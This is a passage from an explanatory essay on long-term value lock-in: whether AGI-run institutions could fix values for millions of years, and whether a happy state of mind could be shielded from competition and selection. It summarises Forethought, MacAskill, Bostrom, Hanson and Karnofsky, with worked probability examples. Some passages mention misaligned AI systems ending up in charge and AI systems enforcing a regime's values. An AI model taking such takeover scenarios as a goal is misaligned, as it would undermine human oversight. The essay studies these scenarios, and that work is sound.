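# Lock-in of values and whether a good state of consciousness could be protected from takeover

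## What lock-in means and how the question of protecting a good state arose

In writing about humanity's long-term future, lock-in means an event that settles some feature of that future that could previously have gone many ways. Most of the literature deals with values and governments, since one ideology or ruler might last for millions of years with the right technology. A smaller part deals with experience, and with whether people who found a way to live in a very happy, capable and kind state of mind could make that state last and protect it from competitors who don't care how anyone feels.

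The question of whether a good state of consciousness could be protected comes from the Qualia Research Institute, a group that studies consciousness. In *The Universal Plot*, Andrés Gómez-Emilsson (2017) called for a "Manhattan Project of Consciousness" to find reliable ways of keeping much of the population in a "super-happy and super-prosocial" state of mind that would also leave people clever and highly motivated. He hoped that people might then make this arrangement permanent, "or at least shield it against pure replicator takeovers". He uses "pure replicator" to mean an intelligence that puts all its resources into surviving and reproducing and is indifferent to how good or bad anyone's experience is, including its own. He thinks its main advantage is that it uses no resources to make the world better.

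Others had already written about where evolution and competition might lead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had worried that evolutionary pressure might take our descendants somewhere terrible, and Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* is about competition that erodes the things people value. The philosopher David Pearce, whom Gómez-Emilsson quotes, is more hopeful. He expects parents to choose genes for cheerfulness once they can choose their children's genes, so that selection itself would increase happiness. Carl Shulman had also argued in an essay, as its title states, that spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading. In Gómez-Emilsson's pessimistic scenario, only painful experiences help anything to survive, so selection favours suffering instead.

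### Defining lock-in

Shulman also co-wrote Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel. The report covers what artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make possible, and it contains the most careful definition of lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It says a feature of the long-term future locks in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and afterwards far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability.

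The three authors use the probabilities that an imaginary, extremely well-informed observer would assign. This observer has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still has to treat the weather, or the exact DNA of future people, as random.

The paper's simplest example of lock-in is human extinction. Another is a future in which many independent groups send out waves of space settlers in different directions, so that nobody can ever again coordinate the whole. The settlers might keep changing forever, but they would never act as one. The paper's main concern is what it calls global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much narrower range than was once possible and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. This need not be permanent, as the paper includes cases that last at least millions of years and substantially affect how good the future is.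 In one such case, our descendants meet aliens after a billion years and everything becomes open to change again.

Another philosopher, Toby Ord, defines lock-in differently, as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change". In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by what we get stuck with: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation that survives in a terrible form. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid his wording because it depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change. For example, an AI system built to dislike any amendment to the constitution it guards might have the power to amend the text but never do so. Whether change is "possible" then depends on whether we count the option the system will never use. They define lock-in by probability instead, which avoids this ambiguity. They acknowledge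 that their definition treats two very different societies alike: one that rashly fixed its first guess about how to live, and one that has thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it would still listen.

William MacAskill, who has written a good deal on the ethics of the far future, thinks theirs is the best definition available and still finds the term awkward. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) he is answering people who say that, extinction aside, the effects of what we do now will wash out over long enough stretches of time. To answer them he needs effects that meet three conditions:

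- they could easily have failed to occur, had history gone another way;
- they can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole span;
- they predictably change how valuable we should expect the future to be.

MacAskill calls this persistent path-dependence. He thinks that in some of the central cases the people in charge could change course but never do, whereas "lock-in" suggests that they can't. The word also suggests that nothing changes. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world after someone built superintelligent AI, its government might later change out of recognition, but which of the two countries it had been could still matter enormously, even in the very distant future. There is also no sharp line, since nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant".

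The two ideas overlap heavily, but MacAskill's third condition excludes some events that count as lock-in under Finnveden and colleagues' definition. Such an event could settle an important fact about the future without making that future better or worse in any way we could foresee. Under MacAskill's framing, a happy society could also matter to the far future without surviving unchanged, as long as it reliably leaves things better than they would have been.

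### Values, regimes and experiences

People often use "lock-in" to mean different things. Holden Karnofsky's definition, in Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century*, covers both who is in power and which religions or ideologies are dominant. Either can last while the other changes, and an enduring state of experience is different from both.

To illustrate how a regime could be locked in, MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able in the 1950s to upload his mind to a computer or train an AGI that closely imitated his personality. He could then have staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, and without outside interference the regime might have lasted indefinitely. Its values would probably have lasted too, although Stalin could still have changed his mind.

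Values can also outlast any particular government. MacAskill's example is a constitution that an AGI understands and enforces, whoever holds office. He sees a weak precedent in the founders of the United States, whose liberal ideals have lasted more than 250 years in modified but recognisable form. He thinks the persistence of values matters much more than the persistence of a person or a regime.

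Gómez-Emilsson wants to preserve a way of feeling. His model is the state that the drug MDMA produces, which he describes as very pleasant and extremely prosocial, and he imagines future, sustainable versions of it helping to hold a society together. Preserving a feeling is different from preserving values, since a society could write happiness into its constitution and still be miserable, or be happy for generations with no settled view of what matters.

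A commenter on the forum version of *AGI and lock-in* gives an example of the first kind of failure. A civilisation has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter, and fills its territory with "hedonium", material arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs then finds what looks like a convincing argument for a new design that is twice as efficient. The argument exploits a flaw in reasoning that is common throughout the civilisation, and the new material is in fact optimised for something else, so the pleasure is lost even though the civilisation's values never changed. The civilisation could have locked in one specific design instead, but that design might have been flawed or far from the best available. In reply, the authors broadly agreed that a civilisation which keeps thinking can go wrong like this, and said they were arguing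 mostly that lock-in is feasible, and hardly at all that it is likely or desirable.

### Replicators and natural selection

The threat in Gómez-Emilsson's question is evolutionary. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the best-known account of what evolution by natural selection requires in 1970. It has three conditions: individuals must vary, the variants must survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring must tend to inherit the traits that made the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out this account along with its critics. Darwin illustrated the process with wolves. Wolves with longer legs catch more prey, so they starve less often and leave more young, which tend to have long legs too. Over many generations, long legs spread through the population.

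The three conditions don't depend on genes or flesh, so people apply them to firms, ideas and civilisations. But they are only approximate. A population can meet all three and stay the same if selection holds several variants in balance. A population can also evolve when its variants leave the same average number of offspring, if one variant breeds twice as fast. The philosopher Samir Okasha points out that the individuals that succeed must also be the ones that pass on their traits. If ruthless firms grow quickly but the firms that spin off from them are no more ruthless than average, ruthlessness won't spread.

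A replicator, in Richard Dawkins's sense, is anything that gets copied, even a photocopied page. David Hull's definition requires that the thing pass on its structure largely intact through successive copyings. Dawkins held that natural selection requires replicators, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) describes other accounts that require only reproduction. The looser requirement suits societies better, since their offshoots resemble them but don't duplicate them. Gómez-Emilsson's concept of a pure replicator is much narrower. A parent who passes on genes but also cares whether the children are happy is not a pure replicator. He says that our genes presumably are, which stretches a definition he wrote for agents and minds.

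How widely the theory of natural selection applies is still debated. Gómez-Emilsson assumes what he calls Universal Darwinism, the claim that natural selection works at every level of organisation, from the quantum foam to, possibly, whole universes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more cautious, reporting arguments for applying the theory to cultural variants, the immune system and even quantum mechanics, but also citing critical work on selection outside living organisms. Anyone who predicts that selection will shape civilisations across the galaxy therefore has to show that those civilisations would vary, differ in their success and pass on the traits that made them more successful.

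### Valence, set-points and singletons

Valence is how good or bad an experience feels. Gómez-Emilsson believes it is a real property of an experience that can in principle be measured, and his whole proposal depends on this.

A hedonic set-point is the level of well-being to which a person tends to return after good or bad events. Psychologists call this return the hedonic treadmill. It is an obstacle to lasting happiness, because a society that improved everyone's circumstances but not their set-points might gradually lose the gain. According to the literature review in *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data*, David Lykken and Auke Tellegen concluded that people adapt quickly, completely and inevitably, and that genes and personality explain nearly all the lasting differences in well-being. Later research by Ed Diener, Richard Lucas and others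 qualified this view but kept the idea of a set-point. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* reports that researchers have found lasting changes in well-being after unemployment and marriage, that set-points differ from person to person, and that most people's are above neutral. So set-points can change and aren't the same for everyone, which is roughly what Gómez-Emilsson needs for his claim that they are at least partly genetic and open to intervention.

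The last term, "singleton", is political. Bostrom (2005) defines it in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship would be a singleton. A democratic world republic could also be one, as could a superintelligent machine that stayed hidden and enforced a few background rules. Even a moral code might qualify, if it required its followers to favour one another and spread until everybody had reason to join. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach.

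A singleton could change which traits lead to reproductive success, and so steer evolution away from outcomes nobody wants. Bostrom thinks a singleton might prove perpetually stable, and warns that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. Gómez-Emilsson expects pure replicators to dominate the long-term future unless someone creates a singleton early. But he leaves open the possibility that evolution has several stable states and that consciousness might do well in some of them.

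### Five claims about the far future

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list five things one might believe about what happens to intelligent life over the next million years and beyond:

- **Extinction.** Humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years.
- **Maximal fitness.** Under Darwinian pressure, intelligent life will spread through the stars and evolve rapidly towards whatever reproduces best.
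- **Moral convergence.** Reflection will reliably lead intelligent life to some particular higher goal, such as making all creatures as happy as possible.
- **Permanent unpredictability.** At no point will it be predictable what intelligent beings will choose over the following thousand years.
- **Early contingency.** It is possible to stabilise many features of society for millions or trillions of years, and in many different shapes, so the long run depends on what happens early.

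If we are bound to end up at extinction, maximal fitness or moral convergence, the future is basically settled already. The hyper-informed observer would know the outcome, and there would be nothing left to lock in. The paper defends early contingency. Since that is a claim about what is possible, it can be true even if the world drifts towards one of the other outcomes because nobody builds the institutions that would prevent it. The paper accordingly allows that one could reasonably argue that any of extinction, maximal fitness or convergence is probable, though it considers permanent unpredictability unlikely.

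Extinction and maximal fitness can also both come true, because extinction here means the end of humanity, while maximal fitness is about intelligent life in general. MacAskill estimates that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. An AI that had killed us would probably build its own civilisation.

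Maximal fitness and moral convergence on happiness seem like opposite outcomes, and they would coincide only if the fittest minds also happened to be the happiest. Gómez-Emilsson says that such luck would probably make him believe in a benevolent God. Moral convergence is also hard to reconcile with early contingency. Finnveden and colleagues concede that if every institution that thought hard enough about ethics ended up behaving in much the same way, only those that refused to do some of the thinking could lock in anything different.

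Gómez-Emilsson, then, takes maximal fitness as the default outcome and early contingency as the way to avoid it. His plan for lasting bliss works only if early decisions can change the outcome and somebody acts in time. People who think that good values can compete successfully against any rival dispute the default. They accept that there will be competition but deny that caring about others has to be a handicap in it. Those who most want to keep early decisions reversible usually take early contingency seriously too, since it implies that a mistake could last as long as a success. Someone confident of moral convergence has less reason to worry, because on that view later generations would find and correct the error.

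## The case that technology could fix values for millions of years

Early contingency, the view that the far future depends on what happens early, requires some features of society to last at least a million years. No government, church or firm has yet lasted 10,000 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, dated October 2022 and published a year later) that institutions have been short-lived for reasons that AGI could remove.

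The argument has three steps. Given AGI, people could keep a detailed record of a wide variety of values without losing any of it. They could then build institutions out of AI systems that competently act on that record. If the countries and groups that hold most of the world's wealth and military strength jointly founded such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

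### Keeping a record of the values

Writing already lets the dead influence the living, but it preserves very little of what they thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral dilemma that a new technology creates. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that people will eventually be able to store whole minds, perhaps through whole-brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain as software. Later generations could then ask it new questions. If emulation never becomes possible, an AGI could spend a long time going through difficult cases with an institution's founders to learn what they would want in each. The values could be almost anything, such as a rule that all major decisions be democratic, a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a particular religion, or a standing order to do whatever some group of people would have wanted.

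This step deals with death and succession. When a ruler dies, the successor may have different ideas, and in a democracy each generation of voters gradually replaces the last. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom the three authors cite, considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. That suggests most dictators lose power for other reasons, so eliminating death would achieve little without the other two steps.

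The record also has to survive its storage. All hardware makes occasional errors, and over millions of years even rare ones would pile up. The simplest form of digital error correction is to keep several copies, compare them regularly and restore whatever the majority has. Suppose there are five copies of a single bit (a 0 or a 1), and each has an independent 1% chance of having flipped by the next check. The majority is wrong only if at least three have flipped. There are ten ways to pick three copies out of five, so the chance that exactly three flip is

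10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² ≈ 0.0000098.

The chance of four or five flipping adds almost nothing to this, so the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 checks. With three copies it would be wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and with seven about once in 2.9 million. Each extra pair of copies cuts the error rate roughly thirtyfold.

An error rate of one in 100,000 would be far too high for an institution that checked its records every year for a million years, since it could expect about ten wrong majorities for every bit it stored. With fifteen copies, the chance of ever losing a given bit in that time falls below one in a million. A stored mind would contain an enormous number of bits and need more copies than that, but the number of copies needed would grow slowly with the number of bits. Engineers also have codes that are much more efficient than plain copying. According to the noisy-channel coding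 theorem, which holds under certain assumptions, increasing storage by a small constant factor is enough to make errors in a sufficiently long message as rare as we like.

A similar method protects calculations. Several machines carry out each part of the calculation, and the most common answer goes on to the next part. If the original calculation takes *w* operations, the protected one takes a number proportional to *w* log *w*. Making a calculation a million times longer therefore adds only a fixed amount of hardware to each step.

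These figures assume that errors are independent. Suppose that at each check there is also a one in 1,000 chance that a single event has corrupted every copy. The majority is then wrong about once in 1,000 checks, roughly a hundred times as often as before, and fifty copies would be no safer than five. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of a meteor hitting a computer, where no clever arrangement of the bits inside would help. They propose spreading copies across the Earth and eventually across space, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

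Distance doesn't protect the copies from every shared cause of failure, though. A fault in a checking program used at every site could spoil every copy, and so could anyone with the authority to rewrite them all. The problem gets worse when the copies are minds voting on what the founders meant, because AI systems with the same design and training may all find the same bad argument convincing. The imaginary civilisation in the previous section lost its hedonium this way. The three authors suggest majority voting only to correct changes of mind that are effectively random.

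### Acting on the record

A perfect record is useless if nobody follows it. Rulers have always had to delegate to people who also want other things, such as safety, status or sex. Many states have fallen to coups that their own soldiers or security forces launched, or could have stopped but didn't. If AGI systems that shared the institution's goals did all its essential work, nobody able to bring it down from the inside would want to.

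This kind of lock-in depends on solving the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that nobody has solved it and that it could be very difficult. They believe lock-in requires solving only a relatively simple version of it, because human-level AI would be enough and nobody would have to control a vastly superior intelligence. A dominant institution could also forbid unaligned rivals, so its own systems wouldn't have to keep up with them. Without that competition, it could spend years examining a single system's reasoning.

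They also argue that the AI's values needn't match the founders' exactly. People who want their values to last might reasonably prefer a single handover of power to an AGI that mostly shares them over a long series of imperfect handovers between human generations. This makes lock-in easier to achieve, but the values that last for millions of years may be a slightly wrong version of what the founders wanted. If someone hoped to preserve a state of mind this way, a small mistake about what makes it good would also last for millions of years.

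The three authors think that if people build more and more capable AI without solving alignment, misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up in charge than the world is to carry on as before, with no stable institutions.

Another difficulty is that an AI system has to keep learning, which might change its goals. An institution could respond by reloading an untouched copy of the original system whenever it faced an important decision. In the extreme, it could prohibit whole lines of thought and halt progress in philosophy or technology to avoid any experience that might change its systems' goals.

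### Preventing disruption

The last step concerns threats from outside the institution: invasion, popular revolt, new technology and natural disaster. It starts from the large assumption that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance.

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before Germany lost the war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies invaded. Outsiders can also change a country without conquering it. Japan almost completely gave up guns while it was isolated, then took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no outsiders, at least on Earth. It would not need to fear a popular revolt either, if it could make loyal AI systems that far outnumbered its population and use them to watch for trouble.

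New technology is a subtler threat because it can change which values succeed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that farming brought larger groups of people together and favoured hierarchy, and that the printing press helped Protestantism spread. But they argue that such changes matter most when the competing groups start out roughly equal. They find it implausible that any invention would let a powerless faction overtake a dominant coalition that has as many loyal agents as it wants. At technological maturity, there would be no major inventions left to make.

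They concede that new technology could bring an institution's aims into conflict. For example, an institution might aim to stay in power, obey its population, and interfere as little as possible with what people believe. If a new technology leads the population to want a different system, the institution has to give up one of these aims. A government that protected a happy society would face the same choice if its citizens began to want something else.

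Natural disasters are a smaller problem. Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about one in 10,000 this century. Asteroids and supervolcanoes endanger humanity mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the sun and kills plants, and an AI civilisation with nuclear power or a few years' stored energy could wait for the dust to clear. The sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life within one or two billion years, so an institution would have to settle other solar systems to last longer.

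The exception is aliens, who might be at least as powerful as the institution when the two first meet. According to the best models the three authors know of, that meeting is probably billions of years away.

### How sure the three authors are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe the first and last steps as solid and the middle one as less certain. They know of no credible objection to the possibility of AI systems whose values never change, but they have no argument that rules out every way values might drift. They are most confident that values could stay fixed for millions of years in a civilisation that stays on Earth, because it could stagnate completely. If it gave up economic growth and new technology, it would have little to learn and so little reason to change its values. It would also never leave Earth, so this route couldn't keep values fixed for trillions of years.

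For longer periods, they leave aliens aside and consider it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They think their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

Their estimates are of what is feasible, and they discuss only briefly whether anybody will do it. They say that hardly anyone might choose to build an institution whose goals they couldn't later revise, and that most people might reach similar ideas about what is good if they thought for long enough. But they also believe that stability might need much less effort than their three steps. If people stopped dying, technology stopped changing, AI systems were easy to align with any goal, and all goals were equally good at winning resources, the world's values might stabilize without anyone planning it.

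### MacAskill's further mechanisms

MacAskill accepts this argument and adds others in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He answers the objection that the future will be in flux because history always has been. He says a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball still ends up in one slot.

In his example, an AGI enforces a constitution, and the original AGI remains available to check that its successors still follow it. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, in place of the Supreme Court. He doesn't think such an arrangement requires a world government. One country could set it up within its own borders, and two rival countries could make a treaty that binds them both indefinitely, provided each could verify that all of the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty.

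Immortality would let people keep power themselves, so they wouldn't need to leave instructions for successors. It would also give selfish rulers a reason to plan for the distant future, since they would expect to enjoy it.

The ability to design successors would have a similar effect even if everyone chose to die. MacAskill expects that most new beings will be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator in such a world wouldn't have to spy on people, because they would have been designed to sincerely support the regime. Values could also be fixed this way without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when an older generation dies and a new one with better views takes over. If moral progress works the same way, a generation that designed its successors to agree with it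 would end that progress, perhaps with good intentions.

People might also lock in their own values. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who edits his own mind so that no evidence could shake his faith, and a political extremist who does the same to prove her loyalty. Some preferences would be self-sustaining, such as wanting to obey a certain teacher and to keep wanting this. Ordinary people might face strong social pressure to make themselves incapable of holding views that their community finds repugnant.

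Technological maturity would remove a cause of upheaval, as in the three-step argument. MacAskill adds that change would slow well before then, as fewer discoveries remained. Better forecasting would also make leaders less likely to lose power through their own mistakes. He thinks a concentration of power, or conditions that make defence much easier than attack, could stop rivals from disturbing whatever arrangement had emerged.

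These mechanisms preserve beliefs, preferences or power, but none directly preserves a feeling. They would help Gómez-Emilsson's project only if someone in power wanted people to feel a certain way and knew how to cause that feeling.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime doesn't need all this technology at the beginning. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a new world government making it very likely that they will stay in power for ten years. In that time, they find ways to make another twenty years very likely, and they use those twenty to secure forty. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, he adds that a group might at first secure only its own position and start fixing laws or values later, without anyone having had a grand plan.

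Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman had described a similar process, in which the founders wouldn't have to commit all the resources needed for stability, have all the technology or decide exactly what to preserve at the start. They would also have a selfish reason to begin. If AGI speeds up technological and political change, a single human lifetime could contain as many wars and revolutions as now occur over many centuries, and rulers might need an unusually stable society to live out their natural lives.

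Whether this leads to permanent lock-in depends on the hazard, which is the chance that a regime that has survived so far will fall in the next period. Suppose the hazard is a constant 1% per century. The chance of lasting *n* centuries is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, and a million years is 10,000 centuries:

0.99^10,000 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

A regime that seems very secure to everyone living under it still has almost no chance of lasting a million years if its security never improves.

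Now suppose that the hazard is 10% in the first period and halves in each period after that. The chance of lasting for ever is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81.

This regime starts with a much higher risk than the other one and has about an 81% chance of never falling. Nearly all the risk comes early, so if it survives the first three periods, its chance of surviving all the rest is above 97%.

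The general condition appears in work on a different danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study whether faster technological progress makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely. In their model, the chance that civilisation survives for ever is

S = e^(−X),

where X is the total of the hazard over all future time. This is above zero only if X is finite. The formula works equally well for the fall of a regime.

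For a regime to have any chance of lasting for ever, its hazard must fall fast enough that the total over all periods stays finite. Suppose the hazard is 10% in the first period, half of 10% in the second, a third of 10% in the third, and so on. The hazard approaches zero, but the total still grows without limit, so the regime would have about a 24% chance of lasting a million periods and no chance of lasting for ever.

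MacAskill's example has a similar weakness if we take it literally. He doesn't say how likely "very likely" is, so suppose the risk is 10% in the first ten years, 10% in the next twenty, 10% in the next forty, and so on. The risk per year halves each time, and the regime has about a one in six chance of reaching a million years, far better than under a constant yearly risk. But its chance of reaching a trillion years is about 2%, and it will certainly fall eventually. The regime has a real chance of lasting indefinitely only if its leaders make each longer period safer than the shorter one before it.

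For values to stay fixed for millions of years, the regime upholding them must be able to reduce every threat it faces. A constant risk of one in 10,000 per century, which is Ord's figure for natural disasters, would by itself leave only a 37% chance of lasting a million years and almost no chance of lasting a hundred million. Finnveden and his co-authors expect an AI civilisation to reduce the natural risks. The regime's leaders must also keep wanting the same thing, since a small but constant chance of a ruler abandoning the project would accumulate in the same way.

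Lock-in also requires that new dangers not arrive faster than the means of dealing with old ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason for optimism about this in the case of existential risk. As a society gets richer, it values survival more relative to further consumption, so it spends more on safety. Under some conditions, the risk at any given time rises for a while and then falls quickly enough to leave a positive chance of surviving forever. This argument applies only partly to regimes, because almost everybody wants to avoid extinction, whereas a regime may have rivals who are also getting richer and want it to fall.

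### Whether lock-in is near

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that learning how this century turned out would, on average, remove about a third of the variance in how good or bad the long-run future might be. Variance measures how spread out the possibilities are. He attributes most of the reduction to things other than human extinction or AI taking control.

A third is a lot for one century out of possibly billions, but it leaves two-thirds of the variance for later. MacAskill doesn't derive the figure from a model, and he says he isn't confident that the events he describes will occur. He cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which in August 2025 gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045, on one definition, and 90% by 2100. In a summary of the paper, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he gives a chance of over one in three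 that within ten years we will see the start of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI advances extremely fast and new technologies follow in quick succession.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson had already objected to an earlier version of these claims from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson argues that immortality is not enough to keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change a lot, and software never dies but still changes and decays. A reader replied that firms do age, because founders leave and the secrets of their success get lost or diluted. This partly answers Hanson, since stored copies of the founders would prevent that loss. But the reply doesn't address how individual people's values change during their lives, and Hanson doubts that AGI would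 keep its values in a separate compartment where learning couldn't affect them.

Immortality isn't enough for a takeover either. Hanson notes that biologists used to think individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria certainly compete. He believes only one of MacAskill's scenarios comes close to producing a single permanent ruler. It is the one in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where one AI system quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity. Hanson calls this "foom" and has long been sceptical of it.

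The 2025 paper partly answers Hanson. MacAskill now argues that one country or alliance could pull ahead without any single AI making such a leap, since even a small lead could become decisive if growth keeps accelerating. Under lock-in escape velocity, a regime could also become permanent gradually. But both replies still depend on AI progress being fast enough for the leader to outpace everyone else, or on rivals being unable to dislodge one another. Hanson's objection still holds if progress is gradual and widely shared.

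Hanson also points out that any power dominating the Earth would have to compete with expanding alien civilisations in about a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue here". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman can accept this, because a billion years of one ideology would still count as lock-in under their definition.

MacAskill's book recommends a long reflection and limits on how dominant any one country can become. Hanson's last objection is that a central power strong enough to enforce these measures might itself lock in values. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under open competition.

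Karnofsky thinks lock-in is a serious possibility, but he has doubts. In Cold Takes he calls his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and lists it among the weakest points in his argument that this may be the most important century in history. He agrees that technology could largely eliminate ageing, generational change, disorder and natural disasters as causes of instability, but competition between societies could remain one. A government with complete control over its own people could still be attacked, and there is no particular reason why better technology should prevent that.

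He suggests some ways it might still end. Whoever first automates science might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in a few months. The great powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty, or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. He also points out that a society that hasn't locked anything in can always do so later, while a few years under a government that wants lock-in might be enough to make it permanent. Finnveden and his co-authors make the same point in terms of probability. If there is some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, a society that lasts long enough will almost certainly enter one. This is a good reason to expect that something will eventually become fixed, but it is little help in predicting when, and no help in judging whether the result will be worth having.

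If competition does continue, Karnofsky thinks the future might still be predictable, though nobody would have chosen it. The galaxy could fill up with the most ambitious, productive and aggressive digital beings, who might do little except strive for resources. A reader of MacAskill's summary raised a similar worry, asking what would happen if several undying institutions had conflicting values. Even if each kept its values perfectly, natural selection could still determine which institutions survived.

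## The case that competition removes whatever does not help reproduction

The people who worry most about competition between societies think it gradually removes anything that uses resources without helping its owner multiply. Leisure, kindness and pleasant experience could all disappear this way.

Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) puts the argument in its most general form. It describes "multipolar traps", in which many parties compete for one thing and somebody discovers how to get more of it by sacrificing something else they all value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the rest have to copy them or die out. Everyone ends up about as competitive relative to the others as before, but without what they sacrificed. Alexander expects this to continue until there is nothing left to sacrifice.

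### Bostrom's two scenarios

Ten years earlier, *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) described what a society might look like at the end of this process. Bostrom was arguing against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution has led to minds, language and civilisation and so will probably keep improving things. He thinks our past is poor evidence for this, because even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, intelligent observers on the rest would still look back on a long record of progress.

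In Bostrom's first scenario, the Mindless Outsourcers, people run their minds as software and can detach parts of one mind and connect them to another. Someone might buy time on a specialised arithmetic module instead of doing their own arithmetic, then hire a language module to put their thoughts into words and an executive module to manage their life. Anyone who preferred to do these things themselves would be like a person who knits their own cardigans, and more efficient minds would eventually outcompete them. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody feels anything. Bostrom doesn't object to machines replacing humans, as long as the machines are conscious and their welfare matters. He accepts that the most efficient bundle of abilities might turn out to be something like a human mind, but he sees no compelling reason to count on it.

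In the second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers are still conscious but do only drab, repetitive work, such as improving the eighth decimal place of some economic measure. Our tastes for jokes, love, games and art helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they might not help our successors do so.

This seems to conflict with the last two centuries, in which people have become richer and had fewer children. Bostrom replies that humans are not adapted to their current environment. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and hardly anybody does. If technology and society stopped changing for long enough, selection would favour people who did want this. Culture could have the same effect sooner. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a religious group who oppose birth control and average nine children per woman.

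Living standards have risen because the economy has grown faster than the population. Software minds could copy themselves almost instantly, and their numbers might double in days. No economy could keep up, because even if settlers spread in every direction at the speed of light, their resources would grow far more slowly than a population that kept doubling. Average income would fall until most minds could barely afford to exist.

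Bostrom also considers whether play and consciousness might survive as a form of showing off. A peacock's extravagant tail shows that it is healthy, because only a healthy bird can grow one, and some human art and humour may work the same way. But minds that reproduce by copying have no mates to impress, and they might prove their qualities with fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect them. Some displays also use up a lot of resources without having any value in themselves, as when rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest destroyed huge amounts of wealth in potlatch ceremonies.

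Bostrom gives three reasons why happy lives might disappear in a free market, even though people who value such lives could pay for them. Powerful competitors could steal from happier people, or influence governments to pass laws that favour them. Happy people's descendants might stop valuing happiness. And even if everyone wanted happy beings to exist in the distant future, each person might leave it to others to pay for them.

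### What a 1% disadvantage does

Suppose two lineages each start with half the population, and one has 1% fewer offspring per generation because it spends something on making its members' lives good. After *n* generations, its share of the population is

0.99^n / (1 + 0.99^n).

This comes to about 27% after 100 generations and about 0.004% after 1,000.

Now suppose the second lineage loses 1% of its size once, at the beginning, and then grows exactly as fast as its rival. Its share falls to 0.99/1.99, or 49.7%, and stays there. So the selection argument needs a disadvantage that recurs. Selection is little threat to a society that only has to design its members well once, but a society that must keep using resources to make them happy could lose almost all of its share, even if it uses very little at a time.

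A lineage that loses the competition can still grow if the total population has room to expand, but otherwise it dies out. If the faster lineage grows by 2% per generation, the slower one still grows by just under 1%. After 1,000 generations, the slower lineage has about 17,000 times as many members as it started with, although it is only 0.004% of the population. But if the total population can't exceed a trillion, the slower lineage falls from 500 billion members to about 43 million in the same time, and to fewer than one after about 2,750 generations.

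Bostrom distinguishes these two ways of being outcompeted and considers both disastrous. In the first case the happy lineage survives, but others have used nearly all the matter and sunlight that could have supported happy lives. He also doubts that the lineage could stop such powerful neighbours from eventually taking what it has. Someone who cares more about protecting an existing happy society than about how much of the universe it fills could be far more content with the first outcome.

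### The pure replicator model

Gómez-Emilsson has a simple model of where a recurring disadvantage might come from. He imagines an intelligence choosing a system to do some job. The system could be a brain, a computer or anything else that turns inputs into outputs, and it might be able to suffer. He writes its efficiency as

e(o|i, s, c),

which means how efficiently system *s* produces output *o* from input *i* under physical constraints *c*, such as the temperature and the materials available. He writes its valence on receiving that input as

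v(s|i).

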